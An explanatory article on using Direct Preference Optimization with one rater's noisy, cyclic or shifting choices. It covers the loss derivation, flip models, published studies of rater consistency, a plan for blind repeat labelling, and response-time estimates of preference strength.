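# Training with Direct Preference Optimization on one person's noisy, inconsistent or cyclic choices

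## How DPO learns from one person's choices

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) adjusts a language model to favour the kind of answers people prefer. A language model assigns a probability to every text that could follow a given text. In DPO, someone reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one, and training then raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed the method as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a reward model to predict people's choices, then use it to score the language model's answers and adjust the language model towards high scores. DPO needs only a fixed set of comparisons and a single training stage.

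In *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training (the tuning that follows a model's initial training on bulk text), Lambert credits DPO with opening up this work when many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF. He thinks it can produce a solid model, but not the best one. Developers of open models such as Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 still used it in 2025, while most laboratories have the engineers to do something more elaborate. For someone tuning a modest model to her own taste, simplicity probably matters more than the last bit of performance. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that DPO was the more stable and better-performing option for learning personal preferences.

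Preference datasets usually pool the choices of many labellers, but DPO doesn't require more than one. Suppose a rater gives 400 judgments, over several sittings, on pairs of answers to her own questions. Each judgment consists of a prompt (the text she sent to the model), a pair (the two answers she read side by side) and a label (which answer she picked). Both answers normally come from the reference model, which is the language model before tuning. A frozen copy of the reference model is kept throughout training because DPO measures every change against it.

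### What a choice reveals about reward

To turn choices into a training signal, DPO needs an assumption about where choices come from. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. Each answer to a prompt has a reward, a single number for how much the person likes it, and the choice probability p, the chance that she picks the first of two answers when judging without a slip, depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

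p = sigma(r(first) − r(second)), where sigma(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

Sigma is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A reward difference of 0 gives 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, 2 gives 0.88 and 4 gives 0.98. Adding the same amount to the rewards of all answers to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, so a reward is meaningful only in comparison with the reward of another answer to the same prompt.

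It's less obvious what p means when there is one rater. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) defines it through the random draw of a human, so if 80% of people prefer the first answer, p is 0.8. With a single rater whose tastes are settled, that share would be either 0 or 1, so the randomness has to come from variation in her own judgments. She might notice the clear example in the first answer on one occasion and its clumsy opening on another. If she could judge the pair afresh many times and would pick the first answer in 80% of them, p would again be 0.8. This is a stronger assumption than the population version, because a person can't actually repeat a judgment afresh when she remembers earlier ones and changes over time.

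### From rewards to the DPO loss

RLHF and DPO share a goal, which is high reward without straying far from the reference model. Write P(y) for the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer y, and Q(y) for the probability that the reference model assigns to it, both for the same prompt. The aim is to choose P so as to maximise

the average of r(y) − beta × log(P(y) / Q(y)),

with the average running over answers drawn from P. The average of log(P(y) / Q(y)) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Beta is the price of each unit of that distance. A large beta keeps the model close to the reference; a small one leaves it free to move.

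If the rewards were known, the best P would have an exact formula. Multiply each Q(y) by exp(r(y) / beta), which boosts answers with high reward, then divide by Z, the sum of those products over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The quantity to maximise then works out as beta × log Z minus beta times the divergence of P from this reweighted distribution. A divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions coincide. So the optimum is

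P(y) = Q(y) × exp(r(y) / beta) / Z.

This formula is hard to use directly, because Z is a sum over every text the model could write. Rafailov and colleagues ran it backwards instead. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = beta × log(P(y) / Q(y)) + beta × log Z.

Any language model therefore implies a reward for every answer, and the first term on the right is what the literature calls the implicit reward. The awkward second term is the same for all answers to a prompt. Since Bradley-Terry uses only differences in reward, that term cancels, and what remains for a labelled pair is the margin:

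margin = beta × (log(P(chosen) / Q(chosen)) − log(P(rejected) / Q(rejected))).

Under Bradley-Terry, sigma(margin) is the probability that the model in training implies for the choice the rater actually made. DPO picks the model under which the recorded choices are most probable, which is the same as minimising the average over all labelled pairs of

loss = −log sigma(margin).

Suppose beta is 0.1, and training has made the chosen answer about 55 times as likely as it was under the reference model (its log-probability rose by 4) and the rejected answer about 400 times less likely (its log-probability fell by 6). The difference between these changes is 10, so the margin is 0.1 × 10 = 1, the implied choice probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. Before training, the tuned and reference models are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.69. Computing the loss takes four log-probabilities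 per pair and a few lines of code. Lambert notes that the two from the reference model never change, so computing them in advance can cut peak memory by about half.

### What one label per pair does

Usually the rater sees each pair only once, so the pair's loss is −log sigma(margin), with no opposing term. This loss keeps falling as the margin grows, from 0.69 at a margin of 0 to 0.13 at 2 and 0.018 at 4, and never reaches a minimum.

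If the rater judged one pair many times and picked the first answer in 80% of cases, 80% of the labels would push its reward lead up and 20% would push it down. The average loss would be lowest at a lead of log(0.8 / 0.2), about 1.39. With a single label, the observed share is 1 for whichever answer she picked, and the matching reward difference is infinite. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues use this case, where a true preference of 0.8 looks like certainty because there are few labels, to argue that overfitting is a real danger for DPO. A few repeats don't remove that danger, because at p = 0.8 three independent judgments all favour the first answer 51% of the time.

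In a simplified setting, every minimum of the DPO loss lies at an infinite margin for any positive beta, even though beta's job is to hold the model near the reference. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, assuming that no answer appears in more than one pair and that the model has a separate adjustable number for each answer. A larger beta can slow the drift towards an infinite margin but does not change the end point. According to Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, RLHF is partly protected because developers regularise the separate reward model, which keeps its rewards finite. DPO has no such model, so it lacks this protection.

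Real training differs from this setting because it stops after a limited number of steps and because the pairs share one set of parameters, so learning from one pair changes the margins of others. If 30 of the invented rater's labels favour short answers and one favours a long-winded answer by mistake, the 30 limit the effect of the one, at least early in training. Fisch and colleagues still think their case is closer to practice than it looks, since there are usually only one or a few labels per pair and a model may have billions of parameters, far more than it needs to fit every label separately. Training then pushes the margin towards infinity, and how large it gets depends on when someone stops the run.

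DPO trains the model toward the answer labeled as preferred, whether or not the label is correct, because the loss contains the label and the two answers but no information about how the label was produced. If the rater meant to pick the first answer but the second was recorded, training keeps increasing the second answer's probability relative to the first, just as it would if the rater had meant to pick the second.

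For a while, a wrong label pushes the model harder than a correct one would. In each training step, a pair's weight is proportional to sigma(−margin), which is large when the model ranks the two answers against the label. Suppose that training on the other pairs has already given the answer she really prefers a lead of 2. If the label is correct, the margin is 2 and the weight is 0.12. If it is wrong, the margin is −2 and the weight is 0.88, more than seven times as much. Rafailov and colleagues had good reason to keep this weighting, because in their experiments a version without it could make the model degenerate. But it also gives the most weight to the labels that most contradict the rest of the data, and some of those will be mistakes.

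A model probably often fits a wrong label through whatever surface feature separates the two answers, such as length or a cheerful opening. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* warns that superficial style cues can dominate the loss when preference signals are noisy. The margin measures only the difference between the two answers, so it can grow while both become less likely, provided the rejected one falls faster. Lambert describes a run on a small Olmo model in which the margin widened, though the log-probability of the chosen answers could still drift down. A falling loss is therefore weak evidence that the model has become more likely to write what the rater liked.

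### Close calls and flips

A surprising label is not always an error. Suppose the invented rater finds two answers nearly equal and picks the first with probability p = 0.55. She will pick the second 45% of the time, and those labels need no correction. The Bradley-Terry model already accounts for them, because it predicts split labels when the rewards are close. With enough labels, the fitted margin would settle near zero.

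A flip is different. It is a recorded label that reverses the choice she would have made without a slip, because she misread an answer or clicked on the wrong side. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, add flips to the Bradley-Terry model with one extra number, the flip rate epsilon. The record shows the first answer as chosen either when she would have picked it and no flip occurred, or when she would have picked the second and a flip did occur:

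recorded choice probability = (1 − epsilon) p + epsilon (1 − p) = epsilon + (1 − 2 epsilon) p.

The effect is to squeeze all probabilities into the range from epsilon to 1 − epsilon. With a flip rate of 0.1 the numbers look like this:

| Reward difference | Choice probability p | Recorded choice probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
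| 6 | 0.998 | 0.90 |

Flips have a large effect on lopsided pairs but none on evenly balanced ones, where either answer is already equally likely to be chosen. Among 100 pairs with a reward difference of 4, plain Bradley-Terry predicts about 2 labels for the worse answer, while the flip model predicts about 11. As the reward difference grows, this share shrinks towards zero under plain Bradley-Terry, but under the flip model it never falls below the flip rate, epsilon. The best place to look for flips is therefore among pairs that should have been easy to judge.

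For any one pair, however, the two explanations can fit equally well. A recorded probability of 0.74 could mean p = 0.8 with a flip rate of 0.1, or p = 0.74 with no flips, and more labels on that pair would only make the estimate of 0.74 more precise. Telling the explanations apart requires an assumption about how many pairs are related, for instance that the flip rate epsilon is the same for all of them. Chowdhury and colleagues' flip model makes that assumption, which may well fail for a person who makes more mistakes on long answers than on short ones. They also treat epsilon as known, and say that in practice one would tune it by cross-validation, trying several values and checking each on held-out data.

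*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) models a chooser who tosses a fair coin with probability alpha and otherwise follows Bradley-Terry, so the probability of a choice is alpha/2 + (1 − alpha) p. This is the flip model with epsilon equal to alpha/2, because half the coin tosses land on the answer the chooser would have picked anyway. The choosers in that paper are language models, but the same arithmetic applies to people. A rater who clicks at random on a fifth of her pairs has a flip rate of 0.1.

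At that rate, about 40 of the invented rater's 400 labels would be reversed. Their effect under plain DPO depends on how many labels each pair has. With very many, flips only shrink the lead, so the model learns the right order but with too little confidence. At p = 0.8, the lead settles at log(0.74 / 0.26), about 1.05, instead of the 1.39 that clean labels would give. With one label per pair, a flip that reverses her usual preference trains the model toward the wrong order, and no other label on that pair counteracts it. Conservative DPO, which smooths the labels, and robust DPO, which corrects the loss for flips on average, are both based on this flip model.

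### Slips, cycles and changes of preference

Slips are the simplest kind of error in one person's labels. Suppose the invented rater asks how long to boil an egg for a soft yolk. One answer gives six minutes followed by cold water, and the other gives twelve minutes. She prefers the six-minute answer, but it is on the opposite side from the answer she preferred in the previous pair, and she clicks the wrong side out of habit. If asked a minute later, she would take the choice back. The flip model describes such slips as long as they are about equally likely on every pair.

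Cycles involve no accident. She asks what a mortgage is and gets three answers: A is long and thorough, B is of middling length, and C is three sentences. Comparing A with B she hardly notices the length and picks A for its detail, and for the same reason she picks B over C. Then she sees C next to A. Now the length is all she notices, and she picks C. Each choice has a reason she would stand by, yet no three rewards can put A above B, B above C and C above A. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, give this as one of the ways in which human choices violate Bradley-Terry, with different attributes deciding different comparisons. Treating the choice of C over A as a flip would be a mistake about her, even if it made the data easier to fit. (Three close calls can also land in a circle by chance, and then there is nothing to explain.)

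A person's choices can contradict each other because her preferences change over time. Suppose she asks for a message telling her manager that her train is cancelled. One draft is two brisk lines, and the other apologises warmly and offers to make up the hours. On Monday she picks the warm one. On Thursday, after a bad week, she sees the same pair and picks the brisk one. Both choices reflect what she preferred at the time. Bradley-Terry and the flip model both give a pair one fixed p regardless of the date, so the two labels pull the margin in opposite directions. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people who repeated their comparisons after three days chose the same side only 68.0% of the time, though not necessarily because their preferences had changed.

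Asking a second rater would not show which of these labels to distrust, because two people may disagree only because their tastes differ. For *RobotEQ 3.0*, a dataset of ten people's preferred robot actions, Zhang, Che and colleagues (2026) therefore measured each participant's reliability using 20 items that the same participant had judged twice.

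## How consistent one person's judgments are

The 68.0% agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is probably the closest published figure to what the invented rater would see if she judged her own pairs twice. Participants supplied real questions they had asked ChatGPT. For each question, a language model wrote one answer with access to notes about the participant's life and one without. The participant compared the two side by side and said whether one was much better, one was slightly better, or they were about the same. Three days later, ten participants repeated their comparisons without seeing their earlier verdicts.

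When people repeated 75 comparisons three days later, they preferred the same answer in 51. Strong preferences were more consistent than weak ones. An answer first judged much better won again in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%), while one judged only slightly better won again in 17 of 29 (58.6%). A coin toss would match the first choice half the time, so a "slightly better" judgment was a poor guide to the same person's later choice. For this reason, the researchers tested their reward model only on "much better" pairs.

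The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval for the overall rate runs from about 57% to 77%, and the true uncertainty is larger because the comparisons come from only ten people. The gap between strong and weak preferences could easily be chance, though it is in the expected direction. The design may also make people look less consistent than they are. Someone who moved from "slightly better" to "about the same" counted as not repeating her choice, so there may have been fewer than 24 outright reversals. The two answers also differed mainly in how they used personal information, and people may not have settled views about that. They would presumably be more consistent when choosing between a clear explanation and a muddled one.

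A person can agree with herself on 68% of repeated judgments without making any slips. Suppose she has a usual choice on every pair and picks it with probability 0.8. Two independent judgments will both match her usual choice 64% of the time and both go against it 4% of the time, for 68% agreement in total. Estimating an error rate from reversals therefore takes further assumptions. Retest agreement also isn't a ceiling on how accurately a model can predict her choices, since a model that always predicted her usual choice would be right 80% of the time. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* describes its reward model's accuracy of 72.8% as approaching the 73.9% retest figure, but a model may be able to predict people's choices more reliably than people repeat them.

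*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that repeated questions can be used to check a rater's effort, because comparing her answers with her own earlier ones excludes differences of taste between raters. The paper assumes that a fully committed rater would seldom contradict herself, although its method can tolerate some disagreement. If 68% is close to typical, careful people contradict themselves quite often, so a single reversal is weak evidence of carelessness.

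Pairwise choices can also give some evidence of consistency when no pair is repeated. For *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement* (2026), five evaluators compared texts written to rebut a claim, and the researchers inferred a ranking from each evaluator's choices. Between 83% and 89% of an evaluator's choices fitted that ranking. This test is easier to pass than a retest because the ranking comes from the same choices it has to fit. For each claim, an evaluator also judged only 170 pairs drawn from 130 texts, so a text appeared in fewer than three comparisons on average, leaving few chances for contradictions.

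### Repeats of other kinds of judgment

The five annotation studies below, from 2025 and 2026, had people judge the same items more than once, but none asked which of two answers was better. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) asked people how similar two model answers were. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026), two researchers marked which uses of "rather than" in scientific papers annoyed them. Experts tagged errors in narration for video clips in *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026), and two annotators scored texts for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025). In *DRACULA* (2026), users chose which steps an AI research agent should take.

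In the table, kappa is agreement corrected for chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. F1 measures the overlap between two sets of selections and is 1 when they are identical.

| Source | What people judged twice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | How similar two answers are, with the sides swapped | Same score out of five in 16 to 19 of 24 repeats |
| Zamaraeva and colleagues | Whether a phrase is annoying | Same label in 76% to 84% of repeats |
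| *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* | Which errors a description contains | Kappa from 0.19 to 0.66, depending on the error |
| *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* | How subjective a text is | Moderate correlation over 250 texts |
| *DRACULA* | Which steps an agent should take | F1 of 0.672 after five months |

These percentages are a poor basis for ranking the tasks. In Zamaraeva and colleagues' main set of phrases, one annotator repeated 76% of their own labels, but the two annotators agreed with each other almost as often, on 73.6% of items. Most of the phrases annoyed neither of them, so they could often agree by chance, and the kappa between them was only 0.18. In Qiu and colleagues' study, no repeated score moved by more than one point, but participants repeated the task within the same round, and some may have remembered their first score.

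On the second pass, the two Estonian annotators agreed with each other more closely than either agreed with their own first scores. Perhaps they had settled on a clearer standard by then. But the researchers had deliberately included texts on which the two had disagreed strongly, and first scores on such texts are more likely to contain mistakes.

The spread between people matters most for someone training on her own labels. Average F1 in *DRACULA* was 0.672, but one user scored 0.945 and another 0.434. Not every change was an error. One user first wanted a report to open with definitions of fall detection because that suited its audience, but later dropped the step because they were now thinking of reading the report themselves instead of sharing it, and they already knew what a fall was. The invented rater can't estimate her own consistency from these averages. Asking herself whether her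 tastes are stable wouldn't settle it either, because people can hold a general principle for years and still waver over which of two answers fits it better. In *PRISM-X* (2026), 92% of 530 people agreed that a description they had written about 22 months earlier, of how an AI should behave, still represented their preferences.

Hesitation seems to be a useful sign that a choice may be unreliable. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), 404 people answered repeated scenarios about patients over at least three sessions. Their answers were less stable when a scenario involved more trade-offs and when they found it difficult, and somewhat less stable when they responded more slowly. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) tracked how people read pairs of answers before choosing. People who went back and forth between the two answers at least twice disagreed with other annotators more often, but rereading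 in general was more common among those who agreed. Repeated switching may therefore mean that a rater is close to indifferent, though rereading alone may just reflect care.

### Slips, fatigue and answer order

Judgments of taste can't be scored for accuracy, so much of the evidence on fatigue comes from tasks with right answers. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) examined human labels for small photographs of things such as cats and trucks. They found nine annotators whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of a session, although all nine had passed the attention checks. The researchers were looking for declines, so their finding doesn't show how common declines are. They also cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared,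 fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning.

Annotation quality can also decline over weeks. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three students who labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, as positive, negative or neutral. Agreement between the students, measured by kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first full batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Two of them also gave the same label in longer and longer runs, which suggests that they were labelling without paying much attention. The kappa scores compare the students with one another, so they don't measure how far any student moved from their own earlier standard. But a single rater can look for runs in her own log, such as long stretches of always picking the left-hand answer. The students sped up from about 20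 seconds per tweet to under 9, but their pace had no meaningful connection with agreement, so speed is a less useful warning sign.

Practice can make a rater more sensitive as well as more tired. One of Zamaraeva and colleagues' annotators found 11.5% of the uses from 2026 papers annoying in the main set and 17.9% in a set labelled later. The researchers suspect that the task had sharpened this person's reaction. A fixed flip rate wouldn't capture such a change in the annotator's standard. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) suggests, without measuring it, that prompts about self-harm, abuse or violence could strain a rater and shift her later choices in the same session. Someone whose prompts are about everyday topics such as mortgages can probably ignore this effect.

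Answer order is another possible cause of reversals. *Tracing How Annotators Think* reports no overall bias towards the first or second answer, but in pooled data one person's bias towards the first can cancel another's towards the second. With only one rater, any such bias would stay in the data. Qiu and colleagues' swapped repeats wouldn't reveal it, because a similarity score doesn't record a choice between the two sides.

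People may also be unaware of such a habit. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, describes an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, and no one mentioned position as a reason.

### Preferences made up on the spot, or missing altogether

A well-rested rater with no habit of favouring one side can still contradict herself. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argue that a response may not express a preference at all. They distinguish four types of response:

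- A genuine preference is a real attitude, though it may not have fully settled.
- A constructed preference forms when someone asks for it, out of whatever stands out at that moment.
- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no preference and replies because the task requires it.
- A measurement artifact comes from a failure in the measuring, such as a confusing task or a person who didn't read carefully.

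Their first dataset is PRISM, in which people scored answers from language models on a 100-point scale. Some people scored the same answer to the same prompt more than once. Of 44 such cases with a gap of at least 15 points, the authors classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person scored the same short greeting 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader could find balanced on one day and evasive on another.

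The 25 non-attitudes make up 57% of cases that the authors selected for being inconsistent, so the share among all judgments could be far lower. The classification also depends partly on what the answer was about. The authors counted very different scores for a greeting as a non-attitude because people have little reason to prefer one greeting over another, but a careless rater could produce the same scores.

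In the second dataset, PluriHarms, people scored how harmful prompts were. When the same person scored two prompts with the same meaning but different wording, the scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of comparisons. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version.

Neither dataset measures how often people reverse a choice between two answers. A person may use a scale inconsistently and still choose the same answer each time. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete answers can be more direct, and that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

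In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average. Part of this may be a ceiling effect, since someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to vary. But if something similar happens within one person, her errors lean in one direction, and using the same flip rate for both answers would describe them badly.

It is less clear how much the four types matter for DPO. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a measurable weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible. They object that such a model of choice can't separate a weak preference from no preference. This may not matter much for DPO, because the margin should be near zero both for two answers the rater values equally and for two she doesn't care about. Variation that follows surface features such as wording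 or position is more worrying, because the model can learn those features.

Repeating comparisons can't detect a wrong criterion that the rater applies every time. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" can look highly reliable on a retest. A rater training a model for herself chooses her own criterion, but she can still lose sight of it. Suppose the invented rater wants answers she can act on quickly, but always picks the one that looks more thorough when she labels. She will look consistent on every retest, and DPO will train the model to write thorough answers.

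In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), participants often revised their first ratings of a model's answers after acting on those answers, especially their ratings of accuracy and relevance. Having someone judge the same pair again without using either answer would probably miss such changes.

### Why asking a rater to confirm her choice is a poor check

Wu's main experiment with people suggests that the easiest way to look for errors, showing the rater her old choices and asking whether she stands by them, would miss most of the wrong ones because she would approve them again.

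Wu recruited 50 people online for an ordinary preference task. They read a prompt and two model answers side by side, picked the better answer and then explained their choice on a separate page. Four times per person, that page showed the answer they had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it. The other answer was no longer on the screen, and there was no A or B label that could reveal the swap. Participants missed 182 of the 200 swaps (91%), and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

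Some participants defended the answer they had rejected. One had picked an explanation that linked Lucifer's name, the morning star, to the planet Venus. The next page showed the rival answer, which wrongly described Lucifer himself as a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate. Others gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so they must have remembered something of it, but they didn't object to the swap. In all, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps. Nine people caught none during the task but described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. Asking people to check their labels fails to correct an error if they notice it but say nothing, just as it does if they miss it.

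The invented rater would probably notice a swapped choice more often than Wu's participants did, because she would be judging answers to her own questions and they were judging unfamiliar text. They agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, which suggests that many pairs were close or that people weren't reading carefully. It might also help if a confirmation page showed both answers with her old choice marked, which Wu did not test. However, Wu's participants saw the swap right after choosing, while the rater might be looking at a choice she made last week.

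Suppose she was no better at catching errors than they were. If she reviewed all 400 of her labels and 40 were wrong, she would catch about four and approve the other 36. She might then conclude that her error rate was 1%, when it was 10%. Approving a wrong label could also change what she likes. Wu cites earlier work on choices between faces, in which a swapped choice carried over into people's later choices.

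A blind repeat avoids these problems because the rater doesn't have to recognise an old choice. She sees both answers again, preferably with the sides swapped, and chooses without being shown her earlier choice.

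## Planning the labelling so that errors can be measured

Blind repeats have to be planned before labelling starts, because once a sitting is over nobody can find out what the rater would have picked half an hour later. Each repeat helps show how far to trust her labels, but it uses up a judgment that could have revealed more about her taste on a new pair.

The invented rater has time for 400 judgments, which she makes in eight sittings of 50. She divides them like this:

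| Part of the plan | Judgments | New pairs | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 pairs judged twice in one sitting | 100 | 50 | Slips, close calls, a habit of favouring one side |
| 40 of those pairs judged again in a later sitting | 40 | 0 | Changes of preference |
| Four prompts with six answers each, all compared | 60 | 60 | Cycles |
| Pairs judged once | 200 | 200 | Her taste across many prompts |
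| Total | 400 | 310 | |

The repeats take the place of 90 new pairs, but they still have some value as training data. When a pair has two opposite labels, its loss is lowest at a margin of zero, so repeats keep the model from learning a large margin on some of the pairs on which she wavers.

Her time is also limited. *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) estimates that people read model-written text at about 233 milliseconds per word. At that speed, reading two 250-word answers takes almost two minutes, and a session of 50 judgments takes more than an hour and a half. Because accuracy can fall within a session, she would benefit from taking a break halfway or asking the model for shorter answers.

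### Repeats within and between sittings

Her preferences have little time to change within a sitting, so if she picks a different answer when a pair is repeated, she probably either made a mistake one of the two times or has no firm preference. Repeating more pairs gives a more precise estimate of her overall error rate.

A script should draw the 50 pairs to repeat at random from her ordinary ones. If she repeated the pairs she had found hard, she would reverse herself unusually often, and the result wouldn't apply to her other labels. The script should leave at least 20 other judgments between the two showings of a pair and give no sign that the second is a repeat. She will still recognise some repeats, so she will probably look a little more consistent than she is.

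The two answers swap sides the second time a pair is shown. Suppose she tends to click left when she is unsure. If the answers stayed in place, she would pick the same one twice and look reliable. With the sides swapped, the habit produces a reversal. Every reversal on a swapped pair means that she clicked the same side twice, so without such a habit she should have about as many left-left reversals as right-right ones. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026), which tracked users' gaze and mouse movements, reports that they read the left answer faster than the right, though this doesn't mean they favour either.

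She sees 40 of the 50 pairs again at least two sittings later. These 40 come from the first six sittings, because pairs from the last two can't be repeated that late. If she reverses herself more often between sittings than within one, her preferences may have changed, or she may have looked consistent within a sitting because she remembered her earlier choices. Using the same pairs for both comparisons helps because, with two separate sets, one might contain more close calls.

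### Full comparisons and obvious pairs

Repeating a comparison can't reveal a cycle, because a cycle involves at least three answers to the same prompt. For four of her prompts, the invented rater therefore collects six answers each and compares all 15 pairs per prompt. Each set of six answers contains 20 groups of three, any of which could be cyclic. If she instead used 15 judgments on five prompts with three answers each, she would have only five groups to check.

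All 60 pairs are new, but they cover only four prompts, while 60 ordinary pairs would cover 60. She should choose prompts that are typical of what she asks, because any peculiarity of those four topics will strongly influence training. She should also judge all 15 pairs for a prompt in one sitting, mixed in with other pairs. If she spread them over several weeks, a change in her preferences could look like a cycle. In one sitting, though, she may remember putting A above B and B above C, and then pick A over C just to be consistent.

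Pairs in which one answer is obviously better, such as the two answers about boiling an egg, reveal slips more directly, because almost every wrong label on them is a flip. The invented rater includes 20 obvious pairs among the 200 that she judges once, and with a flip rate of 0.1 she would get about two of them wrong. She has to decide which pairs are obvious before she judges them, because afterwards she could explain away each mistake by calling the pair hard.

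Obvious pairs teach the model little about her personal taste, since nearly anyone would make the same choices, and they take the place of close to 20 useful new pairs. They may also make her error rate look too low. She can click the wrong side as easily on an obvious pair as on a hard one, but she is less likely to misread an answer when the contrast is plain.

### Strength ratings and ties

Adding a strength rating takes one more click and requires no new pairs. It would probably help her find the labels most likely to change, since people in the three-day retest repeated their strong preferences more often than their slight ones.

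It is less clear that strength ratings improve training. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) tested them on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared answers and marked each preference as clear or slight. Its method trains a reward model to give larger reward differences to comparisons with stronger preferences. The model's score on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, rose only from 52.6% to 53.2%, which could easily be chance. The score reached 55.6% when the method instead measured strength by the agreement among four annotators. The invented rater has only her own choices, so the closest measure available to her is her agreement with herself on the 50 pairs she repeats.

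Letting the invented rater answer "same" would have bigger drawbacks. In MultiPref, 26% of the annotations were ties, and Kaufmann and colleagues discarded them. If she used the option that often, about 80 of her 310 pairs would have no chosen answer, and plain DPO couldn't train on them. Ties also make the repeated pairs harder to interpret, because "A is better" followed by "same" is neither a repeated choice nor a reversal.

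But when the invented rater is forced to choose between two answers she values equally, her label is little better than a coin toss, and DPO treats it like any other label. She therefore always picks an answer, then marks her preference as clear, slight or hardly any. This gives every judgment a direction, which the flip model needs, and still lets her drop the near-ties from training later.

### How response time could reveal the strength of a preference

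Logging when each pair appeared and when she clicked is the easiest part of the plan. It requires no extra judgments, and she needs the dates anyway to look for changes between sittings. The times also help her find some careless labels, since nobody can read 500 words in ten seconds. Several research groups hope to use such times to estimate how strong a preference is, because people tend to decide faster when their preference is stronger.

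The usual explanation is a psychological model called the drift-diffusion model. In the simple version used in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024), a person first spends a fixed "non-decision time" taking in the two options. Evidence then accumulates from zero, drifting towards the first option at an average rate equal to the reward difference, d, while random noise pushes it up and down. The person picks the first option if the total reaches an upper barrier and the second if it reaches a lower one. When d is large, the total reaches the right barrier quickly and noise seldom carries it to the wrong one. When d is near zero, noise decides the outcome and the choice takes longer.

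If the barriers lie at +1/2 and −1/2, the chance of picking the first option is exactly the Bradley-Terry probability, sigma(d). The link with time takes one more step. Count a choice of the first option as +1 and a choice of the second as −1. The total at the moment of choice is half that number. Since the noise averages out to zero, the average total must also equal the rate of drift multiplied by the average time. So

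mean choice / 2 = d × mean decision time,

and therefore

d = mean choice / (2 × mean decision time).

The table shows what this implies for someone who takes eight seconds, on average, to decide between two equally good answers.

| Reward difference | Choice probability p | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 8.0 seconds |
| 1 | 0.73 | 7.4 seconds |
| 2 | 0.88 | 6.1 seconds |
| 4 | 0.98 | 3.9 seconds |
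| 6 | 0.998 | 2.7 seconds |

When the reward difference rises from 4 to 6, the choice probability barely changes, and detecting that change would take hundreds of repeats. But mean decision time falls by almost a third. This is why *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* concludes that response times are most useful for strong preferences and add little for weak ones.

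The formula gives average times, however, and individual times vary a lot. Under the model, the decisions that average eight seconds have a standard deviation of about 6.5 seconds, so a single quick choice is weak evidence of a strong preference. The formula also assumes that the barriers stay fixed. A tired rater who wants to finish may settle for less evidence, which would make her choices faster and less consistent. Her shorter times would then look like signs of stronger preferences, even though her labels had become less reliable.

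### Training on response times

Most pairs have only one recorded time, so a training method has to pool information across pairs. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, start from a simple loss. Let t be a prediction of the mean decision time for a pair, in units that absorb the factor of 2 above. The model learns the reward difference d by minimising the average of

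(choice − d × t)².

The weakness of this loss is that any error in t goes straight into d. If the true reward difference is 2 and the predicted time is 25% too long, the estimate comes out at 1.6. Sawarni and colleagues therefore add a correction that uses the recorded time T and a rough first estimate, d0, which comes from the choices alone:

(choice − (T − t) × d0 − d × t)².

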